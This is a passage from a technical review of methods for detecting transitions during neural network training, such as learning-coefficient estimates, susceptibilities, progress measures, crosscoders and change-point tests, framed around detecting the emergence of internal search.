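This discovery shows why premise 3 is difficult to establish. Hoogland and colleagues had a well-supported explanation of LM3 and LM4 based on the induction circuit, but another circuit was forming in the same period. Some multigrams also moved from the first layer to the second between steps 8,500 and 50,000. This period includes all of LM5, where the original metrics had detected nothing significant.

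### Susceptibilities

A refined LLC still requires someone to choose the data in advance. Susceptibilities cover many individual predictions at once. For a component $C$, and a token $y$ that follows a context $x$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\Big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\Big]$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, $L$ is the average loss and $\phi_C$ is a quantity that depends on the component. The covariance is over random weights near the checkpoint, as in LLC estimation. It measures how the component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of that example. Listing the values for all attention heads gives each token in context a profile, and tokens that the network handles in similar ways should have similar profiles.

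Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed 780,000 such profiles for the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, 60,000 from each of 13 types of text. Their clustering algorithm found 510 groups with many links inside and few to the outside. One group contains the 2 in squared expressions, another the words "True" and "False", and a third opening brackets after function names.

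In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, half of the clusters had a matching feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations down into simpler parts. The clusters also remained coherent in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. Neither result shows that a cluster corresponds to a distinct mechanism. The profiles also cover only attention heads, so a mechanism in the feed-forward layers would appear only indirectly, if at all.

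Gordon and colleagues analysed a trained checkpoint, but their method could be applied to checkpoints throughout training. Their theory predicts that two tokens have similar profiles until the network learns to distinguish the patterns behind them, so new structure might appear as a cluster splitting. They also summarize two earlier studies from 2025. Baker and colleagues linked induction patterns in text to the induction circuit in a 3-million-parameter model, and a follow-up led by George Wang found that susceptibilities to particular patterns start small and then grow quickly.

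### Influence that peaks at transitions

The influence of one training example on another is the change in the second example's loss when the first gets slightly more weight. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that influence should peak during a transition. They estimate it from the covariance between the two losses over random weights near a checkpoint. If a fraction $\pi$ of the posterior is at solution A and the rest is at solution B, the difference between the solutions adds

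$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

to the covariance, where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the differences in average loss on examples $i$ and $j$. If both differences are 2, this term is 0.04 when 1% of the posterior has moved, 0.36 at 10% and 1 at the halfway point. It is largest for the examples on which the solutions differ most, so a peak could also reveal what a transition was about.

They tested the idea in a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats, as the theory of such networks predicts. The dog example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered this learning while it was separating mammals from birds. Influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction.

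Retraining without an example produced a similar pattern. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed examples only for short periods. Removal had the largest effect when estimated influence was at its peak. This is direct causal evidence about timing, which a match between two curves cannot provide.

It is less clear that the peaks come from a posterior divided between two solutions. Lee and colleagues pulled their random draws towards the checkpoint with a strength of 5,000, compared with 1 to 100 in the main experiments of Lau and colleagues, so the draws probably never reached a second solution. The peaks may instead reflect how quickly the network was learning at the time. Lee and colleagues also report that, in language models, the influence of tokens such as delimiters and repeated patterns changed suddenly at known stages.

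### From boundary to explanation

Hoogland and colleagues found matching changes for eight of their ten stages, all except the final stage of each run. They can therefore name something that started or stopped at seven of the eight boundaries between stages. They can't do this for the boundary between LR3 and LR4 because they describe those two stages together.

Most of these explanations rest on timing. A score for bigrams or induction changed during the relevant stage, but in most cases nobody intervened to test whether this development caused the change in the LLC. Zeroing the positional embedding showed that the model had come to depend on it, but not that this dependence raised the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues say that establishing a causal link between the LLC and the development of structure was beyond the scope of their study. The multigram circuit explanation is the best tested,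 because ablations confirmed a prediction about what would change and when.

The unexplained stage, LM5, took up two thirds of the language model's training, and the loss fell almost as much during it as while the induction heads formed. Hoogland and colleagues had unusually good guidance about what to look for, because they chose an architecture in which earlier researchers had already described induction heads. Nobody has a comparable description of search in a language model. These results come from a model with 3 million parameters, and the one comparison here that reached 1.4 billion did not follow a training run.

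None of these studies describes a test for internal search or reports finding it. An induction head retrieves what followed the current token earlier in the context, and a multigram head recalls a memorized sequence. Neither has to evaluate candidates. The LLC has therefore been checked against several simpler mechanisms, but not against search as premise 2 requires.

Researchers could adapt the technique that revealed the multigram circuit for such a check. They could take a network known to search, generate the data with a simpler network that does not search, and measure how much each component encodes about the simpler network's responses at successive checkpoints. If some components lost that information as search formed, the refined LLC would have detected a known case of search emerging.

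## Whether Bayesian phase transitions predict training by gradient descent

Hoogland and colleagues interpreted the stages in their local learning coefficient (LLC) curves as signs that a network had settled near one solution before moving to another. They based this on the theory of Bayesian phase transitions, which describes how a posterior over weights shifts as the number of examples $n$ grows, whereas training moves a single set of weights. The posterior can concentrate in a region that gradient descent would never reach from its starting point. And when developers make many passes over a fixed dataset, $n$ stays constant, so the posterior doesn't change during training even though the weights do.

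If the theory predicted training, it would directly support premise 1. Researchers could use it to calculate whether a network should have moved abruptly from a solution without search to one with search.

### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of transition in a network with only 18 weights. It compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct them:

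$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

$W$ has two rows and six columns, so each of the six inputs has its own two-dimensional vector. (Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions.) In every example, one randomly chosen input has a value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero.

Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the pentagon solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network doesn't represent the sixth input. The hexagon solution represents all six. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The LLCs differ by 1.5 because the hexagon fixes three numbers that the pentagon leaves free to vary (the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias), and each adds 1/2.

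The posterior should shift from the pentagon to the hexagon where their free energies are equal:

$$-0.02055\,n + 1.5 \ln n + 2.75 = 0$$

The solution is $n \approx 601$. The constant 2.75 comes from the prior, which favours small weights. Without it, the crossover would be near 445, so a term the theory treats as minor raises the predicted crossover by about a third. Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior at different values of $n$, using ten datasets for each, and saw it shift from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700. The theory's numerical prediction was therefore correct for the posterior of this small model.

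Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a four-cornered solution, which was meant to take them past critical points with high loss, and another 400 started from posterior samples for $n = 100$. The loss levelled off at the values of the known critical points. When it dropped, the estimated LLC rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Even with the favourable starting point, only about a quarter of one set of 30 runs made any transition.

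### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

The same critical points therefore shape both the posterior and the plateaus of training. Chen and colleagues also hypothesize that if training moves from one solution to another, a Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions exists at some value of $n$. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. They state that the two kinds of transition need not be related. A Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if, for example, the two regions are far apart or a barrier of high loss separates them.

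The posterior made the transition from pentagon to hexagon, but no training run did. Training would have to lengthen and rotate the five existing arrows while growing a sixth. Chen and colleagues allow that SGD might make this transition with a low probability per step.

The table compares this transition with two others. The "4+" solution is a square and the "5+" solution is a pentagon. In both, the network outputs a constant for one of the inputs it doesn't represent. The constant is 1/12, that input's average value. The last crossover follows from the losses and coefficients that Chen and colleagues report.

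| Transition | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Crossover in the posterior | Seen in training on 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4+ to 5 | −0.035 | +2 | $n \approx 380$ | Yes |
| 5 to 6 | −0.021 | +1.5 | $n \approx 601$ | No |
| 5 to 5+ | −0.007 | +1.5 | $n \approx 1{,}590$ | Yes |

At $n = 1{,}000$, the formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon, but training never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. The formula also makes the plain pentagon about 30 times as probable as 5+, but training still moved to 5+. The critical values of $n$ therefore did not predict which transitions SGD would make, although the two it made occurred in the same order as their crossovers.

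This does not refute the hypothesis, which requires only that a crossover exist at some $n$. If the constant terms are negligible, a crossover exists whenever the loss falls and the LLC rises. In practice, testing the hypothesis therefore mostly means checking whether the loss falls as the LLC rises. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics also gives reason to expect this pattern, without involving a posterior. Chen and colleagues found the pattern in all eight of their dynamical transitions, but they call the evidence for an antecedent inconclusive in two of them, because the crossover would occur at such a small $n$ that the constant terms matter.

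A transition in which both the loss and the LLC fell would be a problem for the hypothesis, since the later solution would be more probable at every $n$, ignoring constants. Hoogland and colleagues' language model went through a stage like this while its previous-token heads formed. That stage may not have been a move between two critical points, in which case the hypothesis doesn't apply.

Barriers also limit a more recent theory. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives the emergence of copy heads from a Bayesian posterior, and its predictions match networks trained with Adam. But the match depends on a training procedure that discards runs stuck in poor local minima. Noiseless training can stay in a local minimum forever, whereas noise eventually lets a Bayesian sampler escape. Someone judging a particular training record can't discard the run for getting stuck.

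### Reinforcement learning in a gridworld

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which Chris Elliott and colleagues first released in January 2026 and have since revised, extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable average return and the agent's own. Following a principle from control theory that treats probability as proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, Elliott and colleagues define a generalized posterior

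$$p(w \mid D_n) \propto e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)$$

where $G_n(w)$ estimates the regret of the policy with weights $w$ from $n$ episodes. Earlier versions of the agent may have produced those episodes, so the estimate reweights each one by how much more or less likely the policy $w$ would have been to produce it.

They prove that in a small region around a local minimum of the regret, the free energy is approximately $nG_n + \lambda \ln n$, as in ordinary singular learning theory. The theorem assumes that no episode can earn more than the best average return from its starting position. This assumption holds if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it fails in games of chance, where a lucky episode can beat the best average. If a local minimum is not the best possible, researchers must also verify a condition on the variance of the estimate.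 Any suboptimal policy on which training pauses is such a minimum, so the early stages that the theorem is meant to explain require this extra check.

In the experiment, a mouse moves around an 11 by 11 grid looking for cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes slow routes worth less. The agent is a convolutional network trained with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. There are only 14,520 possible positions of mouse and cheese, so Elliott and colleagues could compute the regret exactly.

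They predicted that training would move between plateaus through sudden drops in regret, and that the LLC would rise at each drop. Both happened. The LLC figures come from 25 runs with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese where possible | 126 | 47 |
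| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

An agent whose training stopped in phase 2 would head for the corner, although the designers wanted it to find the cheese.

The first prediction was not very risky, since researchers had already seen reinforcement learning proceed in stages. The second was a real test, because the LLC could have stayed flat or fallen. But Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these 25 runs to maximize the number with two transitions, so the results show what accompanies transitions but not how common they are.

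The theory also implies something about which phases should occur. Phase 2 becomes the most probable solution only if the posterior's crossover from phase 1 to phase 2 comes before the one from phase 2 to phase 3. Ignoring smaller terms, this requires

$$\frac{126 - 28}{G_1 - G_2} < \frac{329 - 126}{G_2 - G_3}$$

where $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$ are the regrets of the three phases. The second improvement in regret has to be less than about twice the first. Putting the cheese in random cells more often makes the second improvement more valuable, and a discount factor closer to 1 makes the first less valuable because dawdling costs less. Both changes should lead the agent to skip phase 2. In the experiments, runs with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha$ of 0.6 or 0.7 always skipped it, and some with $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\alpha = 0.7$ did.

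This agrees with the theory but also fits a simpler explanation that doesn't involve a posterior. A smaller benefit means a smaller gradient towards phase 2, which could be enough to make an agent skip that phase. A sharper test would calculate the critical number of episodes for each pair of phases and compare it with the number the agent had trained on when it changed policy. Elliott and colleagues present their predictions as qualitative and describe the precise relationship between the posterior and SGD as an open problem.

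The LLC also fell gradually late in phase 3 of every run, while the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

### Attempts to derive a posterior from SGD

A more direct way to close the gap is to start from SGD and work out where it spends its time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material in which regions of low loss are the pores. In ordinary diffusion, the distance travelled grows with the square root of time. In their model it grows as

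$$R(t) \propto t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC and $d_s$, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly SGD spreads through the weights it can reach. They measured an exponent of 0.33 for a language model with a million parameters and 0.004 for the image classifier ResNet18. With an exponent of 0.004, ten times as many steps take the weights only 1% further.

If SGD settles into a steady state, the chance of finding it at weights $w$ is proportional to $e^{-L(w)/D}$, where $D$ depends on the LLC and on a length scale $\xi$ that the researcher chooses. This has the same form as the Bayesian likelihood $e^{-nL(w)}$, but with a different temperature. On this account, SGD approximates a posterior distorted by how easily it can reach each region.

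The derivation assumes large batches, noise that a single number can describe late in training, an approximate steady state, and an LLC that is constant across the region. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say that the last condition tends to hold away from phase transitions. The result therefore describes training between transitions and gives no formula for when one occurs. It also does not cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

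The experiments support less than they seem to. One tests the prediction that $d_s$ never exceeds $\lambda$. But the researchers calculated $d_s$ from the measured exponent, which is $d_s/(2\lambda)$, so the prediction only requires that the exponent be at most 1/2. Confirming it shows that diffusion is slow but doesn't show that the LLC plays a role. In a second experiment, they trained many small networks on a two-class toy problem and grouped the solutions into clusters. After the correction for accessibility, each cluster's share of the SGD solutions nearly matched its share under an approximate posterior. This match is less surprising because they had chosen $\xi$ by checking how well the predicted distribution fitted the observed one.

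There is also some evidence against a steady state. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers for 1.6 million steps at fixed learning rates. In a network too small to memorize its training data, the loss and the spread of the weights settled, except at the lowest learning rates. In a larger network at low learning rates, neither settled. The effective temperature decayed towards zero, and SGD kept lowering the loss. A language model trained on more text than it can memorize resembles the small network in this respect, but its learning rate usually falls during training, so it may not have time to settle at any temperature.

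Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies what noise does once the loss is zero. A simple case of his result is

$$V(x_1, x_2) = x_1^4\, x_2^2$$

which is zero everywhere on both axes. Moving off the $x_1$-axis raises the loss quadratically, so the LLC there is 1/2. Moving off the $x_2$-axis raises it with the fourth power, so the LLC there is 1/4 (away from the point where they cross). Suppose the weights start on the $x_1$-axis. Noise constantly pushes them slightly off it, and the gradient that brings them back also has a component along the axis. For a small learning rate, the average effect is a drift of $-2/x_1$ towards the crossing, which becomes stronger without limit as the weights approach. Once there, they move onto the $x_2$-axis and stay on it.

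Larsson's analysis suggests that noisy training generally drifts from zero-loss regions with a higher LLC to those with a lower one. This could explain the slow decline of the LLC late in phase 3 of the gridworld. The drift is the opposite of a typical Bayesian phase transition, in which the loss falls and the LLC rises, and it does not explain how a network finds a better solution.

The assumptions are strict here too. The loss has to be analytic (equal to a convergent power series around every point), which excludes ReLU networks, and training has to start at weights where the loss is zero. The noise has to be equally strong in every direction, unlike SGD noise, which in deep linear networks nearly vanishes along modes that have yet to grow. Larsson has not proved that training converges to the process he describes, or joined the movements within separate regions into one process. He analyses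 a fixed dataset with a shrinking learning rate, while singular learning theory analyses a growing dataset, and he lists the connection between them as an open problem.

### Critics of singular learning theory

Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize from limited training data. How a network generalizes depends on the prior and on how its weights map to functions, and he says the theory abstracts away from both. He describes a polynomial model in which he thinks the solution with the lower LLC is the less plausible one, much like the lookup table in Lau and colleagues' example.

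In the replies to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet was not sure that the original version of this example worked, but agreed that such models exist. He answered that the LLC measures complexity relative to a given model, not the length of the shortest program for a function. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how heavily parameterized models can generalize at all, but conceded that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize well. For now he sees its value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse agreed that it may help there.

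Skalse's other objections concern the assumption of infinite data, especially when combined with an analytic loss. He argues that in a landscape where valleys cross, a random walk need not spend most of its time near the crossing if the loss is not analytic. If the loss is analytic, he expects the landscape to be flatter near the crossing, creating a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Larsson's example fits that expectation, so the two disagree more about whether real networks resemble the analytic case than about the mathematics.

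*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* suggests that in a model with very many weights, the theory's errors could be enormous at any realistic $n$, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. The successful prediction near $n = 600$ came from a model with 18 weights, so it does little to address this concern. Another participant in the discussion of Skalse's post expects realistic datasets to be large enough for measuring approximate versions of the theory's quantities. That would justify using the LLC to describe a network, but not relying on the free energy formula for exact predictions.

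Skalse does not object to treating gradient descent as Bayesian learning, because he thinks the two are similar in practice. The participant mentioned earlier disagrees and thinks the difference matters more than many people realize. Networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize the answers even when a solution that generalizes is available, and he says nobody can explain this without distinguishing SGD from sampling. This is the more serious objection for a training record because it concerns which solution a particular run reaches.

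Another objection is to the term "phase transition", which researchers often use for any S-shaped loss curve. In physics, a phase transition occurs when a different state comes to have the lowest free energy, and a curve can be S-shaped for other reasons. In the two-layer linear network, a mode rises along an S-curve just because each weight's rate of change depends on the other weight. Defenders of the theory reply that a Bayesian phase transition does meet the physicist's definition, with the posterior as the physical system. Calling a transition dynamical is a weaker claim, since it means only that training was near one critical point and later near another. In 2023 the defenders granted that nobody had established Bayesian phase transitions outside toy networks, though they were fairly confident that such transitions exist. As Barez and colleagues note, a researcher who looks for the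 component behind a sharp drop in loss may correctly find only gradual changes.

### A measurement at each checkpoint

The LLC can still be used without assuming the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* treats the neighbourhood of a single checkpoint as a "local Bayesian model", so it doesn't matter how training reached those weights. The estimate can still be wrong for the reasons given earlier, but it doesn't require SGD to sample from a posterior or reach equilibrium. Evidence for premise 2 can therefore include changes in the LLC between checkpoints. Interpreting those changes as moves from one solution to another requires further evidence from the network's behaviour or its components.

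The idea that the Bayesian theory can predict when a transition will occur in training remains a hypothesis. Predicting a transition to internal search would require the loss and LLC of a searching solution that the network may not have found, a rule for converting training steps into a value of $n$, and some reason to think that no barrier keeps training from reaching that solution. In the superposition model, Chen and colleagues knew the loss and LLC of the hexagon exactly, and the theory still did not predict whether SGD would reach it.

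## Comparing checkpoints without singular learning theory

A change in the LLC shows that a network's solution has changed, but not what the network learned. Several other methods compare checkpoints without any theory of the posterior. The most precise ones require researchers to know the mechanism in advance. Methods that don't require this can detect unexpected changes, but their results are harder to interpret.

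### When researchers know the mechanism

A progress measure is a quantity that tracks how far a particular mechanism has formed, even before it is visible in the network's behaviour. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, derived two such measures from a network they had fully reverse-engineered. The network is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs but did badly on the rest until about epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

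The finished network treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles. For a frequency $k$, its score for a possible answer $c$ contains the term

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\Big)$$

which is largest when $c$ is correct. One frequency isn't enough. With $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1, but with $k = 35$ the same wrong answer scores −0.990. This network adds up five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed all other components from its outputs, the loss fell by 70%.

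The first progress measure, restricted loss, is the loss when only the five key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the outputs. It falls as the circular mechanism becomes able to solve the task by itself. The second, excluded loss, is the loss on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed. It rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

| Epochs | Ordinary loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
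|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls on training pairs, stays high on test pairs | Falls | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat on both | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly on test pairs | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The mechanism formed gradually over 8,000 epochs, a fifth of the 40,000-epoch run. Test loss dropped suddenly afterwards, while weight decay (a constant pressure towards smaller weights) was removing the memorized answers. Test accuracy therefore shows when the memorized answers were removed, not when the mechanism formed. The mechanism's gradual formation is a counterexample to any general claim that new mechanisms form abruptly.

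These measures take little compute, but Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to find out what to compute. They also had to get the key frequencies from the finished network, because these differ between seeds (one seed used only 40, 44 and 53). They describe a version that doesn't need the key frequencies in advance, which excludes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest loss, but it still relies on the network using frequencies. In some networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, the cosine terms explained only 71–74% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 95% in the main network. A progress measure for search could similarly fail on a network that searches in a different way.

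Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task in which knowing part of the solution barely lowers the loss. The input is a string of bits, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to learn which $k$ bits to use. A guess that includes even one wrong bit is uncorrelated with the answer, so the loss stays flat for most of training and then drops sharply.

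Barak and colleagues found hidden progress, meaning steady improvement that the loss and the error rate do not show. If SGD instead wandered until it found the right bits by luck, some runs should have found them early, but none did in a million random trials.

They prove this for a simplified network that puts the bits into $k$ groups, each with one relevant bit, and multiplies one weighted sum per group. If all weights start at 1 and the steps are very small, the irrelevant weights stay at 1 while each relevant weight grows according to

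$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}$$

The table applies this equation to four groups of 100 bits. It gives the approximate error rate at each point.

| Share of the time needed to solve the task | Each relevant weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 75% | 2 | 49.97% |
| 96% | 5 | 48.9% |
| 99% | 10 | 39% |
| 99.75% | 20 | 8% |

After three quarters of the time, the relevant weights have doubled, but the network still performs close to chance. A researcher who knew which weights to watch would see them growing long before the error rate changed.

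In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since initialization. This change grew during the plateau and behaved differently when they trained the network on noise. Measuring it requires no knowledge of the relevant bits, so in principle it could reveal an unexpected mechanism. In a language model, however, many weights change at once for many reasons, so the largest change would be little evidence about any one mechanism.

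### When researchers know the behaviour

Researchers who lack a full description of a mechanism can start from a behaviour and an internal structure that seems related to it. Angelica Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* for grammar in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Earlier work had found that some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. To track this structure, they chose the best head for each relation and measured how often it attended most strongly to the right word. They tracked behaviour with a benchmark that tests whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair.

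In all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and this single drop contained two transitions. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of the drop, and grammatical accuracy began to rise sharply later in it. Both changes remained abrupt when the team replaced accuracy with continuous measures.

To test whether the structure mattered, they trained further models with an extra term in the loss:

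$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma_{ij}$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the strongest attention between them. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Treatment of the attention structure | Loss | Grammatical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
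| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Permanently suppressing the structure prevented the sharp rise in grammatical accuracy. This is better evidence than a match in timing or a comparison of finished models, where the structure's strength did not correlate with grammatical ability across seeds. But accuracy under suppression was well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model could learn part of the grammar some other way. The penalty may also have disrupted something closely related to the measured structure.

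Briefly suppressing the attention structure slightly improved the model, although the advantage faded with longer training. Angelica Chen and colleagues explain this by competition between the structure and another strategy, which appeared at about step 6,000 when they suppressed the structure. If they kept suppressing it until after this strategy had emerged, the attention structure never rose sharply, even after they lifted the penalty. Lifting the penalty while the strategy was emerging produced the worst models.

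Nobody was looking for this other strategy, which became noticeable as an early bend in the loss curve once the expected structure was missing. Suppressing a suspected search mechanism could likewise cause a network to learn something else, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of search. It would also take a lot of compute, since every setting and seed needs its own training run.

Circuit tracking measures how a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a task, forms during training. Researchers ablate the components at successive checkpoints and record how much performance drops, which requires no new training. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, suggest 8 to 15 checkpoints with roughly geometric spacing. This takes little compute, but the checkpoints are far too sparse to measure how long a short transition lasts.

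*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) gives evidence that an analysis of one checkpoint or model size can carry over to others. Researchers should still identify the circuit again at each checkpoint, because individual components can change roles. For example, the first-layer head in the small language model moved from memorized sequences to bracket matching, so someone who followed only its original task would have recorded a decline and missed the new function. Tracking also starts from a task, so it can't reveal a circuit for a task that nobody tests.

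### When researchers know neither

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several checkpoints at once. If $a_c(x)$ stands for the activations of checkpoint $c$ on a text $x$, its basic form is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c E_c\, a_c(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a_c(x) = D_c\, f(x) + d_c$$

Training adjusts the matrices so that each $\hat a_c$ is close to the real activations while only a few entries of $f$ are active. Each entry of $f$ is a feature shared by all the checkpoints, and $D_c$ determines how much it contributes at checkpoint $c$. A feature that contributes almost nothing at an early checkpoint and a lot at a later one probably formed between the two.

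*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied this method to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from language model pretraining. One feature detects the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans". Its share of the measured effect fell from 0.53 at the first checkpoint to 0.33 at the second and 0.15 at the third. In general, simple or uninterpretable features faded, and detectors for more abstract grammar had emerged and strengthened by 286 billion tokens.

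A crosscoder can find features that nobody has named in advance, which makes it one of the more promising methods for finding unexpected structure. It has two weaknesses for detecting search. First, search compares candidates and selects one, and a list of features may include the candidates without showing that any comparison takes place. Second, a crosscoder's reconstruction is imperfect. Substituting reconstructed activations for the real ones mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 for checkpoints far apart in training. In the earlier example, search that helps on one token in 10,000 reduced the total loss by 0.0002, so a crosscoder could leave out that entire mechanism and still reach its usual accuracy.

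Comparing two or three checkpoints also shows only roughly when a change happened. Checkpoints that are far apart produce more dead features (ones that never activate) when compared, so covering a long run takes many overlapping comparisons. Someone then has to interpret the features that changed.

Hidden Markov models require even less knowledge of a network's internals. Such a model assumes that a sequence of measurements comes from a process that moves between a few hidden states, each with its own typical values. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. They usually trained 40 runs per task, rescaled each statistic to a common range, and fitted a hidden Markov model that assigned every checkpoint to a state. (The study of Pythia seeds described earlier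 also sorted checkpoints into states in this general way.)

On modular addition, the fastest runs went directly from the initial state to the low-loss state, while slower runs passed through one or two others first. Hu and colleagues found that, early in training, the overall size of the weights fell by a moderate amount in the fast runs and by a smaller or larger amount in the slower ones. The statistics therefore revealed differences between runs without requiring knowledge of angles or frequencies.

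However, a boundary between states does not prove that a transition occurred. An image classifier learned smoothly in all 40 runs, yet the method still divided its training into a chain of states. To see how this can happen, suppose that a statistic rises in a straight line over 100 checkpoints. A one-state model has to treat the whole rise as variation around a single average. Using a separate state for each half of the run cuts the remaining variance to a quarter, which raises the log-likelihood by $50 \ln 4 \approx 69$. The Bayesian information criterion, which Hu and colleagues used to choose the number of states, subtracts only $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 100 \approx 2.3$ for each extra parameter, so it strongly favors two states even though nothing abrupt happened.

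The states can still be useful as labels. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) used the same 14 statistics to divide language model training into five states, then compared how long models spent in each under different data orders. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) fitted states to the weights of models trained on successive periods of changing data, then checked the states against behaviour. It found that a model generalized better to periods in its own state than to periods in other states. Researchers could apply a similar check to checkpoints by testing whether behaviour changes more across a boundary between states than over an equally long stretch within one state.

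The 14 statistics take little compute, but training a large model 40 times takes a lot. Small mechanisms are also likely to go unnoticed in averages over many weights. If a network has 144 equally large components and the sum of squared weights in one of them grows by 10%, the norm of all the weights rises by only about 0.035%.

### Telling a transition from ordinary drift

All of these methods produce series of measurements, and someone has to decide whether a bend in a series is a real change. Angelica Chen and colleagues located abrupt changes with the formula

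$$t^* = \arg\max_t \big[f(t+\Delta) - 2f(t) + f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

which picks out the step where the slope increases most. This is a reasonable way to date a break that is already obvious, but it always returns a step, even for a smooth curve or pure noise. In a flat series of 150 checkpoints with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $\Delta$ equal to one checkpoint, the largest bend will typically be about $6\sigma$.

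Change-point testing asks whether the largest bend is larger than ordinary drift would produce. Applied to checkpoints, a test could work as follows:

1. Fit a null model, which describes how the series would behave without a transition. It should include a smooth trend, the effect of the learning-rate schedule, and noise that persists between neighbouring checkpoints.
2. Simulate a few thousand series from this model, with the same spacing as the real checkpoints.
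3. Find the largest bend in each simulated series.
4. Flag the real series if its largest bend exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

The result depends heavily on the first step. Consecutive checkpoints share most of their history, so a random deviation can last for many checkpoints. Under a null model with independent noise, such a deviation would look like a transition. But if the trend is too flexible, it will fit a real transition and hide it, especially one that takes several checkpoints.

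Testing many series also produces false alarms. With one series for each of 144 components and a 5% false-alarm rate, about seven components would be flagged even if nothing had happened. The usual correction divides the 5% by 144. For normally distributed noise, this raises the threshold from 1.6 to 3.4 standard deviations, so a change has to be about twice as large to count. When components tend to change together, simulating all the series jointly and comparing the bend in each real series with the largest bend anywhere in the simulation misses fewer real changes.

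Such corrections limit false alarms, but premise 2 is false if the test misses a transition to search. A false alarm only leads to some extra analysis. Researchers who want to support the premise should therefore accept a looser threshold and examine more candidates. They should also add artificial changes of known size and duration to the real series and report how often the test detects them.

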